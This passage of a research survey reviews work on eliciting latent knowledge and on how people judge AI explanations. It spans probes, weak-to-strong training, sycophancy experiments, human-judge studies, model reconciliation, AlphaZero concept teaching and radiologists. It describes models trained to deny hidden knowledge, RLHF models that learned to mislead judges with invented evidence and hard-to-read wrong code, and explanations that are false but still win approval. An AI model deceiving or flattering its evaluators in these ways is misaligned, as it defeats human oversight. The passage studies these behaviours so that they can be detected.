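All of this assumes that a model can represent the truth while giving a different answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), by Alex Mallen and colleagues, provided early evidence that some models do. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), simple linear probes could recover correct answers from inside these models even when their outputs were wrong. A linear probe takes the numbers a network computes while processing a question, multiplies each by a fixed weight, and adds up the results. A high total might mean "true" and a low one "false".

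*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites other early results that suggest the same conclusion. In 2022, Burns and colleagues found directions in a model's activations that track truth, without using labels of what the model internally represents. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell showed that a model's internal states can help predict whether its statements are true, even when the text is misleading.

Researchers have since tried to extract more specific secrets. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. Neither the prompt nor the training data contained the word. They recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its internal computation.

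Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues later trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it (*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, 2025). One family acted as if it knew the user was female but denied knowing this when asked. The researchers judged each method of eliciting the secret by whether it helped another language model guess it. The most effective methods used prefilling, in which the investigator writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Prefilling requires no access to the model's internal computation.

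*MechELK* (2026) first locates the parts of a model that seem to carry the relevant knowledge, then changes them to check that they affect the answer, and finally steers the model towards expressing that knowledge. The paper reports that this method identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* instead trains a second persona within the same model to reveal the model's latent knowledge.

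In the tests of secret knowledge, the model hides a fact that the investigator would understand immediately, so the investigator lacks evidence. The secret is also present throughout, so the event is not rare. These results make it more plausible that a model that knew about the memory attack would carry a readable trace of it, but they don't establish that an investigator could recognise the trace. A signal for an unknown effect in transistors might look like noise to an investigator who would immediately understand a word such as "moon".

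A probe fitted to answers that people can check has the same problem as a reporter. It may pick up what people will think instead of what is true, since both match those answers equally well. The tests avoid this problem because the researchers planted the secret themselves and could check whether a method had found it.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

A strong model trained on labels that contain mistakes might also give correct answers without anyone looking inside it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, the strong models corrected some of the weaker models' mistakes without seeing the true answers, but copied others.

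One explanation is that the student already has a clear concept of a right answer. That concept may fit the labels more simply than an exact account of the teacher's mistakes would. Burns and colleagues tested this by first training the student, without labels, on material related to the task. This training was meant to make the relevant concepts more prominent in the model, and it reliably improved the student's accuracy.

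This is how a preference for simplicity could help the direct translator despite a few wrong labels. But the teachers in these experiments made mistakes mainly because they lacked skill, and not only on rare events. A student gains little by copying such scattered mistakes, as with careless labelling errors.

An evaluator whose model of the world lacks a mechanism makes the same error each time that mechanism matters. A student model that has picked up this pattern can match the evaluator's labels more closely by learning the truth plus a single exception that reproduces the error. The rarer the event, the less the student gains from learning the exception, but we can't determine from weak-to-strong experiments with ordinary mistakes how rare the event would have to be for the student not to learn it.

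*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* gives sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, as an example of a simple mistake that remains after this kind of training. It proposes a method meant for such cases.

### Telling the model who is judging

Alec Harris and colleagues, who propose the method, put a description of the evaluator into each training prompt. One prompt might describe an evaluator with strong progressive views, and another an evaluator who is easily swayed. They then match the example answer or the reward to that description. When people use the trained model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any described in training. The researchers hope the model will have learned how the evaluator affects what counts as a good answer and will extend that pattern to the better evaluator.

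The first experiment was about political bias. The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer pairs of opposing political prompts from four points of view: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative and strongly conservative. From the progressive points of view, it wrote strong answers to progressive prompts and weak answers to conservative ones, and from the conservative points of view it did the reverse. The researchers trained three versions of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 3,150 of these pairs. One version had the correct description of the evaluator in each prompt, one had no description, and one had randomly shuffled descriptions.

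They then used 1,350 new pairs of prompts to ask for answers from an unbiased perspective, which had never appeared in training. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each pair of answers treated the two sides equally.

| Training | Pairs treated equally | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Correct descriptions | 64.8% | 0.5% |
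| No further training | 82.0% | 8.7% |

Correct descriptions improved the result by about 15 percentage points, and the shuffled version shows that extra text in the prompt wasn't the reason. However, the model was more even-handed before any of this training, though it also refused more often, so the method limited the damage from biased examples but didn't repair all of it. Because a judge from the same family as the model that wrote the training answers may favour that model's style, the researchers treat the numbers as a guide to the direction of the effect.

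The second experiment is closer to training on approval. A user answers a one-digit addition problem, such as 3 + 4, and the model must call the answer correct or incorrect. About half of the users' answers are wrong. The model earns 1 point for pointing out a mistake and *s* points for agreeing with a wrong answer, where *s* measures how easily the evaluator is swayed. It earns at least 1 point for agreeing with a right answer and nothing for rejecting one.

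During training, *s* varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, which the prompt described as a suggestibility of 33% to 100%. When the user is wrong, agreement therefore earns an average of 1 point, the same as honesty. Without access to the evaluator's suggestibility, a model gains nothing on average by choosing one over the other, apart from a temporary bonus the researchers added for varied answers. With access, it earns the most by being honest when the suggestibility is below 67% and agreeing when it is above, for an average of 1.125 points when the user is wrong.

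The researchers trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, nine times in each condition and tested it at 0% suggestibility, which was outside the training range.

| Training | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |
| No further training | 47.4% | 52.6% |

The two figures in the last row add up to 100%, which suggests that false agreement is reported as a share of all problems, including those the user got right. If so, the original model agreed with about 95% of wrong answers, and the model trained with correct descriptions agreed with about 43% of them.

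That average combines two very different outcomes. Six of the nine runs learned to respond strongly to the description, while the other three remained sycophantic. If those three stayed near 47%, the other six must have averaged about 9%. The method worked well in those six runs, but a developer couldn't count on any single run succeeding.

Another reason for caution is that the researchers chose which saved version of the model to keep by testing it at about 17% suggestibility, although they had left levels below 33% out of the training examples. This is reasonable for problems like 3 + 4, where everyone knows the answer, but developers would have no such test for events that no available evaluator can judge. The tasks were also small and artificial, and the researchers did not compare their method with inoculation prompting, a related technique in which the training prompt explicitly justifies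 the bad behaviour so that the model won't show it under ordinary prompts.

The first experiment used biased evaluators, and the second used a reward formula that always had the right answer but sometimes gave a higher reward for agreement. Neither involved an evaluator who lacked evidence, skill or a mechanism. The errors were also common. More importantly, the second experiment rewarded honesty about wrong answers whenever the evaluator's suggestibility was below 67%, so the model had to extend a behaviour it had already practised under fairly strict evaluators to an even stricter one.

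A model would have to generalize further to report a mechanism that none of its training evaluators understood. Suppose developers train a model with three evaluators for the SmartVault: a guard who detects 50 of 100 difficult attacks, an engineer who detects 80, and an engineer with AI assistants who detects 95. After training, they give the model a prompt describing an evaluator who knows everything that happened. The model might conclude that it should report the truth in all 100 cases, or it might conclude that the new evaluator is an even better engineer and keep giving the answer it learned in training for the five attacks that no engineer understands.

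Harris and colleagues discuss a general form of this objection, that a model may interpret a description in terms of the real evaluators it fits, and may discount an ideal evaluator. They reply that the model has an incentive to learn about its evaluator from any information it gets, so even an unrealistic description should have some influence. They accept that developers will describe evaluators imperfectly, but think describing the faults in feedback is easier than giving faultless feedback. They remain unsure whether models would discount an ideal evaluator. An experiment could test this with a simulated vault in which the last five attacks depend on a mechanism that none of the three training evaluators has.

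## Experiments with human judges

Experimenters choose a simulated evaluator's beliefs, but real people bring their own, including beliefs about how an AI thinks, and these affect what they take from its explanations.

### Comparing an explanation with one's own

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) assume that people expect an AI to see things as they do. In their theory, someone who reads an AI's explanation compares it with the explanations they would have given for each possible answer, and leans towards the answer whose explanation is most similar.

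The theory deals with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's classification of it. For an image *x*, a map *e* and a possible answer *c*, the formula is Bayes' rule again:

P(c | e, x) ∝ p(e | c, x) × P(c | x)

P(c | x) is how likely the person thought it, before seeing the map, that the AI would answer *c*. The other term, p(e | c, x), measures how well the map fits that answer. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", because the results still have to be scaled so that the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1. The fit depends on similarity:

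p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − similarity)]

Similarity measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the AI's map matches the map people would draw for that answer. The number λ sets how quickly the fit gets worse as the two maps diverge.

In one trial, people had to say whether the AI had classified an image as a toaster or a quill. Suppose they start out 80% sure it chose "toaster". The AI's map has a similarity of 0.2 to the map they would draw for a toaster and 0.8 to the one they would draw for a quill. If λ is 5, the map fits "quill" about 20 times better, and their probability for "quill" rises from 20% to about 83%.

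Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 images. A standard image-recognition network had classified 30 of them correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants saw two labels, one of them correct, and predicted which one the network had chosen. One group of 41 people saw only the image, and another group of 46 also saw the saliency map. Two more groups, of 65 and 72 people, marked the regions that mattered for the correct label and for the wrong one, and the researchers used these markings as the human maps in the comparison.

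In 73% of their responses, participants who saw no saliency map predicted that the network would choose the correct label, although it had done so for only about a third of the images. The maps made predictions about 14 percentage points more accurate when the network was wrong and about 3 points less accurate when it was right. Across the images, the theory's predicted accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with participants' actual accuracy. Part of this correlation comes from the starting beliefs, which Yang and colleagues took directly from the group that saw no maps, but the full formula predicted people's responses better than those beliefs alone.

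The small loss on correct answers is the most important result here. Yang and colleagues had expected something like it, because a network can attend to strange features and still be right. For example, a person might be 80% sure that the network chose the correct label, then see a map with a similarity of 0.3 to their own map for that label and 0.5 to their map for the wrong one. With the same λ, their confidence falls to about 60%, even though the network was right and the map accurately shows how it reached its answer.

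Participants predicted the network's answer, though, and did not have to say whether they approved of it. They also knew what toasters and quills look like, so they could imagine an explanation for either label, and the experiment did not test what happens when someone has no concept of a cause. Such a person can't imagine what an explanation involving that cause would look like. One way to extend the formula to this case would be to set the similarity for that cause to zero. Every familiar cause would then fit the AI's explanation at least as well, whatever the explanation was.

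### Approval before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared approval with correctness directly. They wanted to know whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would make a model's wrong answers more convincing, even if nobody intended it to.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 people hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and 10 students with Python experience had 10 minutes to decide whether it worked.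 They could write their own tests and run the program. Judges in both tasks earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two training signals. One imitated people's earlier judgments of answers and arguments, and the other came from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare replies from different chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests available. This imitated the students, who in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

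The table shows how judgments changed on 250 randomly chosen questions for each task. The figures for approved wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers approved | All judgments that were mistaken | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
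| Reading, ChatbotArena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

People approved of the models more often after training, although the models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Judges of the trained programming model spent slightly longer on each program, 558 seconds instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes when judging the trained models, so a few gullible judges don't explain it either.

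Training made the reading models better at arguing for wrong answers. Before training, a model's argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which judges easily noticed. After training, the arguments were more consistent, their invented evidence was more believable, and their errors about cause and effect were harder to spot. In one case, an argument included invented quotations full of economic statistics, and a judge agreed with it because of the statistics.

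The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so judges had to rely on their own three to five tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but was easier to recognize as wrong.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether answers were actually correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This supports the view that the flawed signal caused the problem, as one would expect from the 100 confident mistakes in a million labels.

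However, the judges' difficulty differed from that of the SmartVault's observers. The judges lacked time and skill, and someone who walked them through the passage could have changed their minds. In the reading task, the answer counted as correct was the one that three to five people had chosen with no time limit, so a question whose true answer people would reject even after careful thought could not have been labelled correctly in the data.

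It is also unclear whether the models could tell that their answers were wrong. They were small, with about seven billion parameters, and may often have argued persuasively for answers they had not identified as wrong. The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval. Wen and colleagues conclude that a method that detects deliberately trained deception may not detect deception that arises without such training. Alternatively, the approval-trained model's activity may have contained no clear sign of the errors because the model, like the judges, had not detected them.

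### Adding an opponent

Some of the material for the reading task came from debate experiments, in which two sides argue for opposite answers before a judge. An opponent can point out an invented quotation or an argument that switches answers halfway through, which a hurried judge working alone might miss. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that more persuasive debaters led judges to more truthful answers. The advocates trained by Wen and colleagues had no opponent, and they became more convincing without becoming more truthful.

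In most debate experiments, the debaters can read a passage that the judge can't, so a debater can win by quoting the sentence that settles the question. But if the dispute is about whether repeated memory access can corrupt a camera, no sentence in the passage will settle it for a judge who has never heard of the effect. The honest debater can describe the mechanism, and the opponent can reply that such things hardly ever happen, which the judge already believes.

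### Telling people the missing fact

People approve wrong answers, but they also reject right ones. Research on robot planning comes closer to studying the second mistake. A robot's best plan can look wasteful to someone who lacks a fact about the robot or its surroundings.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a set of changes to the person's model. The robot and the person each have a model of the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions, including what each action requires, changes and costs. Write C(π, M) for the cost of a plan π in a model M, and C*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan needs explaining if it is the cheapest in the robot's model but not in the person's:

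C(π, M_robot) = C*(M_robot), but C(π, M_person) > C*(M_person)

The robot then looks for changes to M_person that would make its plan optimal in that model too. A set of changes that does this is called a complete explanation.

The example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may fall over. To take a block to another place, it plans four steps: pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, and put the block down. A person who doesn't know that Fetch may fall thinks three steps are enough and tucking the arm is a waste of time. If each step carries a one-point penalty, the robot's plan totals four points and the person's totals three.

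The robot can explain its plan by telling the person that it can only move with its arm tucked. Once the person adds this fact to their model, the three-step plan no longer works in that model, and the four-step plan is the shortest one that does.

The person still doesn't know that the robot can move only with its torso lowered, or that tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. Neither fact matters yet, but if they later learn only that the torso has to be low, the robot's plan will look wrong again because no step seems to lower it. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no later correction of this kind can undo it. Here, a monotonic explanation also has to mention that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

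The missing requirement resembles the missing arrow in the memory example. The person understands arms, torsos and movement, and lacks only a connection between them. Unlike in the memory example, though, the person is supposed to believe the robot. The theory treats adding "moving requires a tucked arm" as no harder than adding a fact that contradicts everything the person has seen. Chakraborti and colleagues note that the robot could assign different penalties to different changes, and these penalties could represent how hard each change is to believe. The robot would then choose easier explanations when several would work, but this would not make a necessary fact more credible.

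The robot also has to know what the person believes, and *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that the original method takes this as known. It further assumes that the person can work out the best plan as well as the robot can. People don't reason perfectly, but *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that studies have still found the explanations useful in many situations.

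### Judging a robot's route

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a second paper with the same main title, tested the idea on people. Participants imagined a robot searching a building after a disaster. Rubble had closed some paths and others had opened up, so the robot's map differed from its human commander's.

In the first study, 22 participants took the robot's role and explained 12 routes by marking changes on the other person's map. The 12 participants who could explain as much as they liked mostly marked every difference. The 10 who had to be brief mostly marked only the changes needed to make the route look best, as the theory's shortest complete explanation does. Both groups were more confident that such changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many of those who could explain at length also added their own comments.

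In the second study, 27 new participants played the commander. They saw a route on their own, possibly outdated, map and had to decide whether it was the best route or merely one that worked. They gained 50 points for a correct judgment and lost 20 for a mistaken one. They could also give up 5 points for an explanation, or skip the map. Those who asked for an explanation judged correctly in the large majority of cases, and most participants said they had come to trust the robot more.

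The robot could also avoid explaining itself by choosing a route that already looked good on the commander's map. Such routes had an average cost of 16 in the robot's own model, almost three times the 5.5 for its best routes, which needed explanations with an average of 2.5 changes. A compromise route, which needed an explanation with a single change, had a cost of 8.5. Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route already looked best on their map, perhaps because the scoring encouraged caution.

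This is the most encouraging result with human judges, since people who would have thought a good plan wasteful came to see that it was good. But participants already knew that rubble can block a corridor and that their map might be out of date. The robot gave them the evidence they lacked about the building, and they had no reason to doubt it, so the study can't show whether they would have accepted a true explanation that sounded absurd.

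### When a false fact works as well

The test for a complete explanation asks only whether the plan now looks best to the person. A false explanation can pass it too.

Suppose Fetch falsely tells the person that it can put a block down only if its arm is tucked. If the person believes this, they will think that the three-step plan fails and that the robot's four-step plan is among the shortest that would work. They would think the same after the true explanation, so they approve the plan in both cases. But if they later drive the robot somewhere with nothing to put down, a person who heard the false explanation may leave the arm out and tip the robot over, while one who heard the true explanation will tuck it.

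The 2017 method rules this out by allowing only changes that agree with the robot's own model. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, point out that without this rule the robot could give false explanations that are shorter or easier to follow. In their example, a rescuer takes a roundabout route because rubble blocks the path in several places. An honest explanation has to list every blockage, because no single one explains the route. A shorter but false explanation is that a particular door is blocked, which would account for the whole route.

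On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 147 people judged whether such a lie would be acceptable. About a third considered a person lying to another person, a third a robot lying to a person, and a third a person lying to a robot. Participants leaned towards accepting the lie, most clearly when the listener was a robot, with about 60% in favour. When told that the listener would find out afterwards, they no longer leaned towards accepting it unless the listener was a robot.

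Participants read that the lie would satisfy the listener, so their answers concern ethics and do not show that it would work. The case that false additions can win approval therefore rests on the formal argument and on the reading task, where invented statistics convinced judges. The formal argument is stronger when the true cause is unfamiliar, because a false explanation that uses familiar causes can then be both shorter and easier to believe. An AI looking for the smallest change that would win approval would have two reasons to choose it.

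Chakraborti and Kambhampati also asked about an explanation that was true but that the rescuer had not used when planning. The explanation was that the left and right parts of the building are not connected in the upper part of the map. Only 15% of those who imagined a human teammate objected, and more than half approved. People may therefore be comfortable with a translation into simpler terms than the AI used in its reasoning, which is roughly what a direct translator would offer them.

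### Changing what people see

An AI could also leave the person's model alone and change the evidence. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, designed an assistant that does this for people who misread what they see. Car mirrors that make objects look further away are a familiar source of such errors. The assistant predicts what a person will conclude from each observation it could show them, then shows the one that will bring them closest to its own belief:

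chosen observation = the õ that minimises D(b ‖ b_person(õ))

Here b is the assistant's belief about the current situation, b_person(õ) is the belief it expects the person to form after seeing õ, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the assistant doesn't know how the person interprets observations, it estimates this from their past actions by looking for a way of interpreting the observations that would make those actions sensible, given what the person was trying to do.

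The same 12 people tried four tasks. In a navigation game, they had to find their way across a grid of 25 squares without seeing where they were. At each step, a message named one object in front of them. The experimenters had left some objects off the participants' maps, so messages about those objects were useless. Other objects appeared in several places on the map, so messages about them gave only a rough idea of position.

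One assistant assumed that people knew every object, so it kept mentioning unique landmarks that were missing from their maps. The full version of the assistant learned from participants' moves that they gained no information from these messages, and it mentioned only landmarks that were both unique and on the map. With this version, participants reached their goals significantly faster than without help. The omission helped here, and it resembles an AI answering in its evaluator's terms and leaving out whatever the evaluator can't interpret.

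In another game, players had to keep a lunar lander level. Reddy and colleagues suspected that people underestimated small tilts, so they let the assistant alter the tilt indicator. The assistant learned to exaggerate the tilt by a different amount for each player, and players kept the craft more level. The exaggerated reading seems to have given them a more accurate idea of the tilt. In a driving game whose picture sometimes froze, the assistant replaced the frozen picture with a prediction of the current one, and people stayed on the road better. In the last task, people identified handwritten digits as rows of pixels appeared one at a time. They were right 74.2% of the time when the assistant chose the rows and 71.7% when the rows were chosen at random.

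These improvements were measured in a small group, and in the navigation and lander games people always used the full assistant last, so practice may have helped them. Reddy and colleagues think practice was probably not the main cause, because performance improved sharply when the assistant was introduced. They inferred people's beliefs from their actions.

More importantly, the assistant corrected errors in how people read observations. In each task it assumed that people understood how the world changes and what their actions do. A driver who treats an old picture as current still knows that turning the wheel turns the car. The evaluator in the memory example reads the picture correctly but doesn't know that the AI's actions can corrupt it.

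The same method could still change that evaluator's belief. To bring the observers from even odds to its own 98%, the AI would need to show them something they consider 49 times as likely with tampering as without it. It might show them a camera with a cut cable. They would correctly conclude that tampering had occurred but be wrong about how, so they would look for a cut cable instead of protecting the computer's memory. They would also have to let the AI decide what the camera shows, which is the power they feared it might misuse.

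### How rare the events were

None of these experiments used rare events. Yang and colleagues chose images so that the network was wrong on about two thirds of them. Wrong answers were also common in the reading and programming tasks, and players in the rescue game expected their maps to be out of date. The closest thing to a rare event is a program that fails only on unusual inputs. A judge who tries only a few inputs will probably miss the fault, but one who tries the right input would see the failure and believe it. The rarity therefore makes the evidence harder to find without making the truth sound implausible.

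One practical reason to avoid rare events is that studying them requires many participants. If an obstacle that players had no concept of had appeared on one rescue map in a hundred, the 27 players, who judged 12 maps each (324 in total), would have met it about three times. Researchers would need more than 800 players to collect 100 judgments of it. They could show it to the same players more often, but people who keep meeting something they can't explain will begin to suspect an unknown cause, as the observers did after enough emissions in the Game of Life.

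A cheaper design would give each player eleven ordinary maps followed by one with the strange obstacle. The obstacle would be new to every player, and 100 players would provide 100 judgments. Half the players could hear the true explanation of the robot's detour, and the other half could hear a false one about rubble. The researchers could then compare how often each group approved.

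## Surprising AI judgments in Go, chess and medicine

Experts have also met surprising AI judgments in their own fields, and people could sometimes check later, at least in part, whether the AI was right. Checking is easiest in board games, because the rules determine who wins, and harder in medicine, because doctors often have no test that would settle a diagnosis.

### A move nobody expected

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised both Lee and the commentators. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes the move as a new and exceptionally strong idea, and as a prominent example of machine knowledge that people lacked.

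An unlikely move is different from an unlikely event. A program trained on human games might give a move a one in 10,000 chance of being a strong player's choice. That number predicts what people would play. Whether the move is good depends on the rules and on how the opponent can reply, so the program may still rank it as the best move on the board. Everyone could see that AlphaGo had played move 37, so they could doubt only whether the move was good.

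Rarity is still some evidence against a move, because strong players usually recognise good ones. Suppose 1% of the moves they would never consider are excellent. If a beginner who places stones at random plays one of these moves, an onlooker should think it 1% likely to be excellent. If the player is instead a program that is 200 times as likely to pick any given excellent move from this group as any given poor one, the probability is about 67%. AlphaGo had already won the first game, so onlookers had some reason to take it seriously.

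AlphaGo also won the second game, but the win is weak evidence that any one of its hundred or so moves was good. Players can test a move better by working through the possible replies. Everything that makes the move good follows from rules they already know, so a surprised commentator is not missing a mechanism in the strict sense. The commentator is more like the SmartVault observer who overlooked vulnerability number 9 but could follow the attack once someone explained it.

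### Searching a chess program for new ideas

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues could nevertheless read many human chess concepts from the activity of its neural network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. The figures below come from the paper's 2023 preprint.

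The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, chose different moves. The difference came from what AlphaZero had learned late in its training, so these positions probably involved difficult ideas.

AlphaZero chooses a move by using its network to guide a search through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and several that it considered worse. They recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, after each move. They then looked for a list of weights, *v*, that would separate the two kinds of continuation:

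minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ are the activations at step *t* of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ are those of a worse one. As in a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations gives a score, and the preferred continuation must score at least as high as the worse one at every step. Keeping ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, small makes most of the weights zero, which leaves out irrelevant information. The score then measures something the plan increases, such as the activity of the pieces. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

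The search for concepts in AlphaZero produced many candidates, including ideas people already knew and patterns that fitted only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others. A concept counted as teachable if the earlier version learned more from its examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

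The researchers also wanted concepts that were new to people. They fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, then checked which set of activations could better reconstruct each concept's weights. They kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games did better regardless of how many components they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first stage. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages.

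The second filter measures what appears in human games, which is not quite the same as what people know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but seldom get the chance to use it.

### What four grandmasters learned

The students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words.

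| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Schut and colleagues report percentages, and the counts here are calculated from those and the number of puzzles at each stage. All four players improved, but the fourth improved by only one puzzle. The later puzzles may have been easier, and the players had had some practice by then. The researchers checked that the student network learned more from a concept's examples than from random positions, but they didn't make that comparison for the grandmasters. "Correct" means only that the player chose AlphaZero's move.

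In one puzzle, most players would continue a promising attack on the black king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to the first rank to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan eased the pressure on the king and gave Black time to respond, but it was the only one that kept White's advantage.

Another concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, often on both sides of the board. One grandmaster solved none of its four puzzles before being taught the concept and two of the four afterwards. In one of the early puzzles, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where Black could chase it away with a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster would have chosen immediately. The detour made Black push the pawn, which created a weakness that later allowed White to sacrifice the queen successfully. When the grandmaster saw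 the continuation, they called the bishop move clever.

Teaching could also fail. When the concept was to favor space over material, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the teaching but missed a similar one afterwards, rejecting it because Black could try to hold on to an extra pawn. The researchers also noticed grandmasters often mentioning AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles and then choosing a different one. They suspect that familiar strategies still seemed safer. If so, teaching led the grandmasters to consider the strange move but not always to accept it.

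This is evidence that people can learn at least some of what an AI knows from examples alone, without having a name for it. But the grandmasters already knew about pieces, space and king safety. Schut and colleagues conjecture that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it considers relevant in a given position and how it combines them. The grandmasters could also confirm AlphaZero's ideas by playing through the moves. An observer who had never heard of memory corruption would have to accept a new fact about transistors, and could not confirm it by thinking about cameras.

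The teachability filter makes it hard to generalise further, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that another version of AlphaZero could learn from a few examples. Many of the 97.6% that failed this stage may have been familiar or useless, so the figure doesn't measure what people can't learn. But if some of AlphaZero's knowledge is very hard to pass on, this method would tend to leave it out.

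### How far radiologists move towards an AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists used a slider to give the probability of each abnormality and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Some radiologists read the same X-ray with and without the AI, so the researchers could measure how much its predictions changed their assessments.

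The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's fell by about 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced their average error by 4%.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with two adjustable weights:

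log(final odds) = b × log(evidence from the AI) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. Someone who followed Bayes' rule exactly would have *b* = 1 and *d* = 1. The best-fitting model gave *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight and their own opinion most of its proper weight.

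For example, a radiologist thinks an abnormality is 10% likely, then sees an AI prediction that favours it by 20 to 1. Bayes' rule would raise the probability to 69%. With the estimated weights, the probability rises only to about 24%, so the radiologist still thinks the patient probably doesn't have the abnormality.

Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI failed to help, because someone who gives good advice too little weight should still improve somewhat. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own. Both opinions came largely from the same X-ray, so the AI was partly repeating what the radiologist had already seen.

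Radiologists who ignore this overlap can move in the wrong direction. According to the model, this happened in 22.5% of assessments, where the AI made radiologists less accurate. In another 25.1%, they moved in the right direction without overshooting and became clearly more accurate. In the remaining 52.4%, they moved in the right direction but could overshoot, and on average they became slightly less accurate. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

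### Whether surprise increases the discount

Agarwal and colleagues did not directly test whether radiologists discount advice more heavily when it surprises them. Their formula gives the AI's evidence the same weight however far the prediction is from the radiologist's own view. They also tried a more flexible model, which switched decisions at close to the point the simpler formula predicted. This gives no sign that the discount grows with surprise, though a study designed to test for that might find it.

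Even a constant discount on the AI's evidence does more harm when the advice is surprising. The table uses the estimated weights to calculate how strongly the AI's evidence must favour an abnormality before a radiologist considers it as likely as not.

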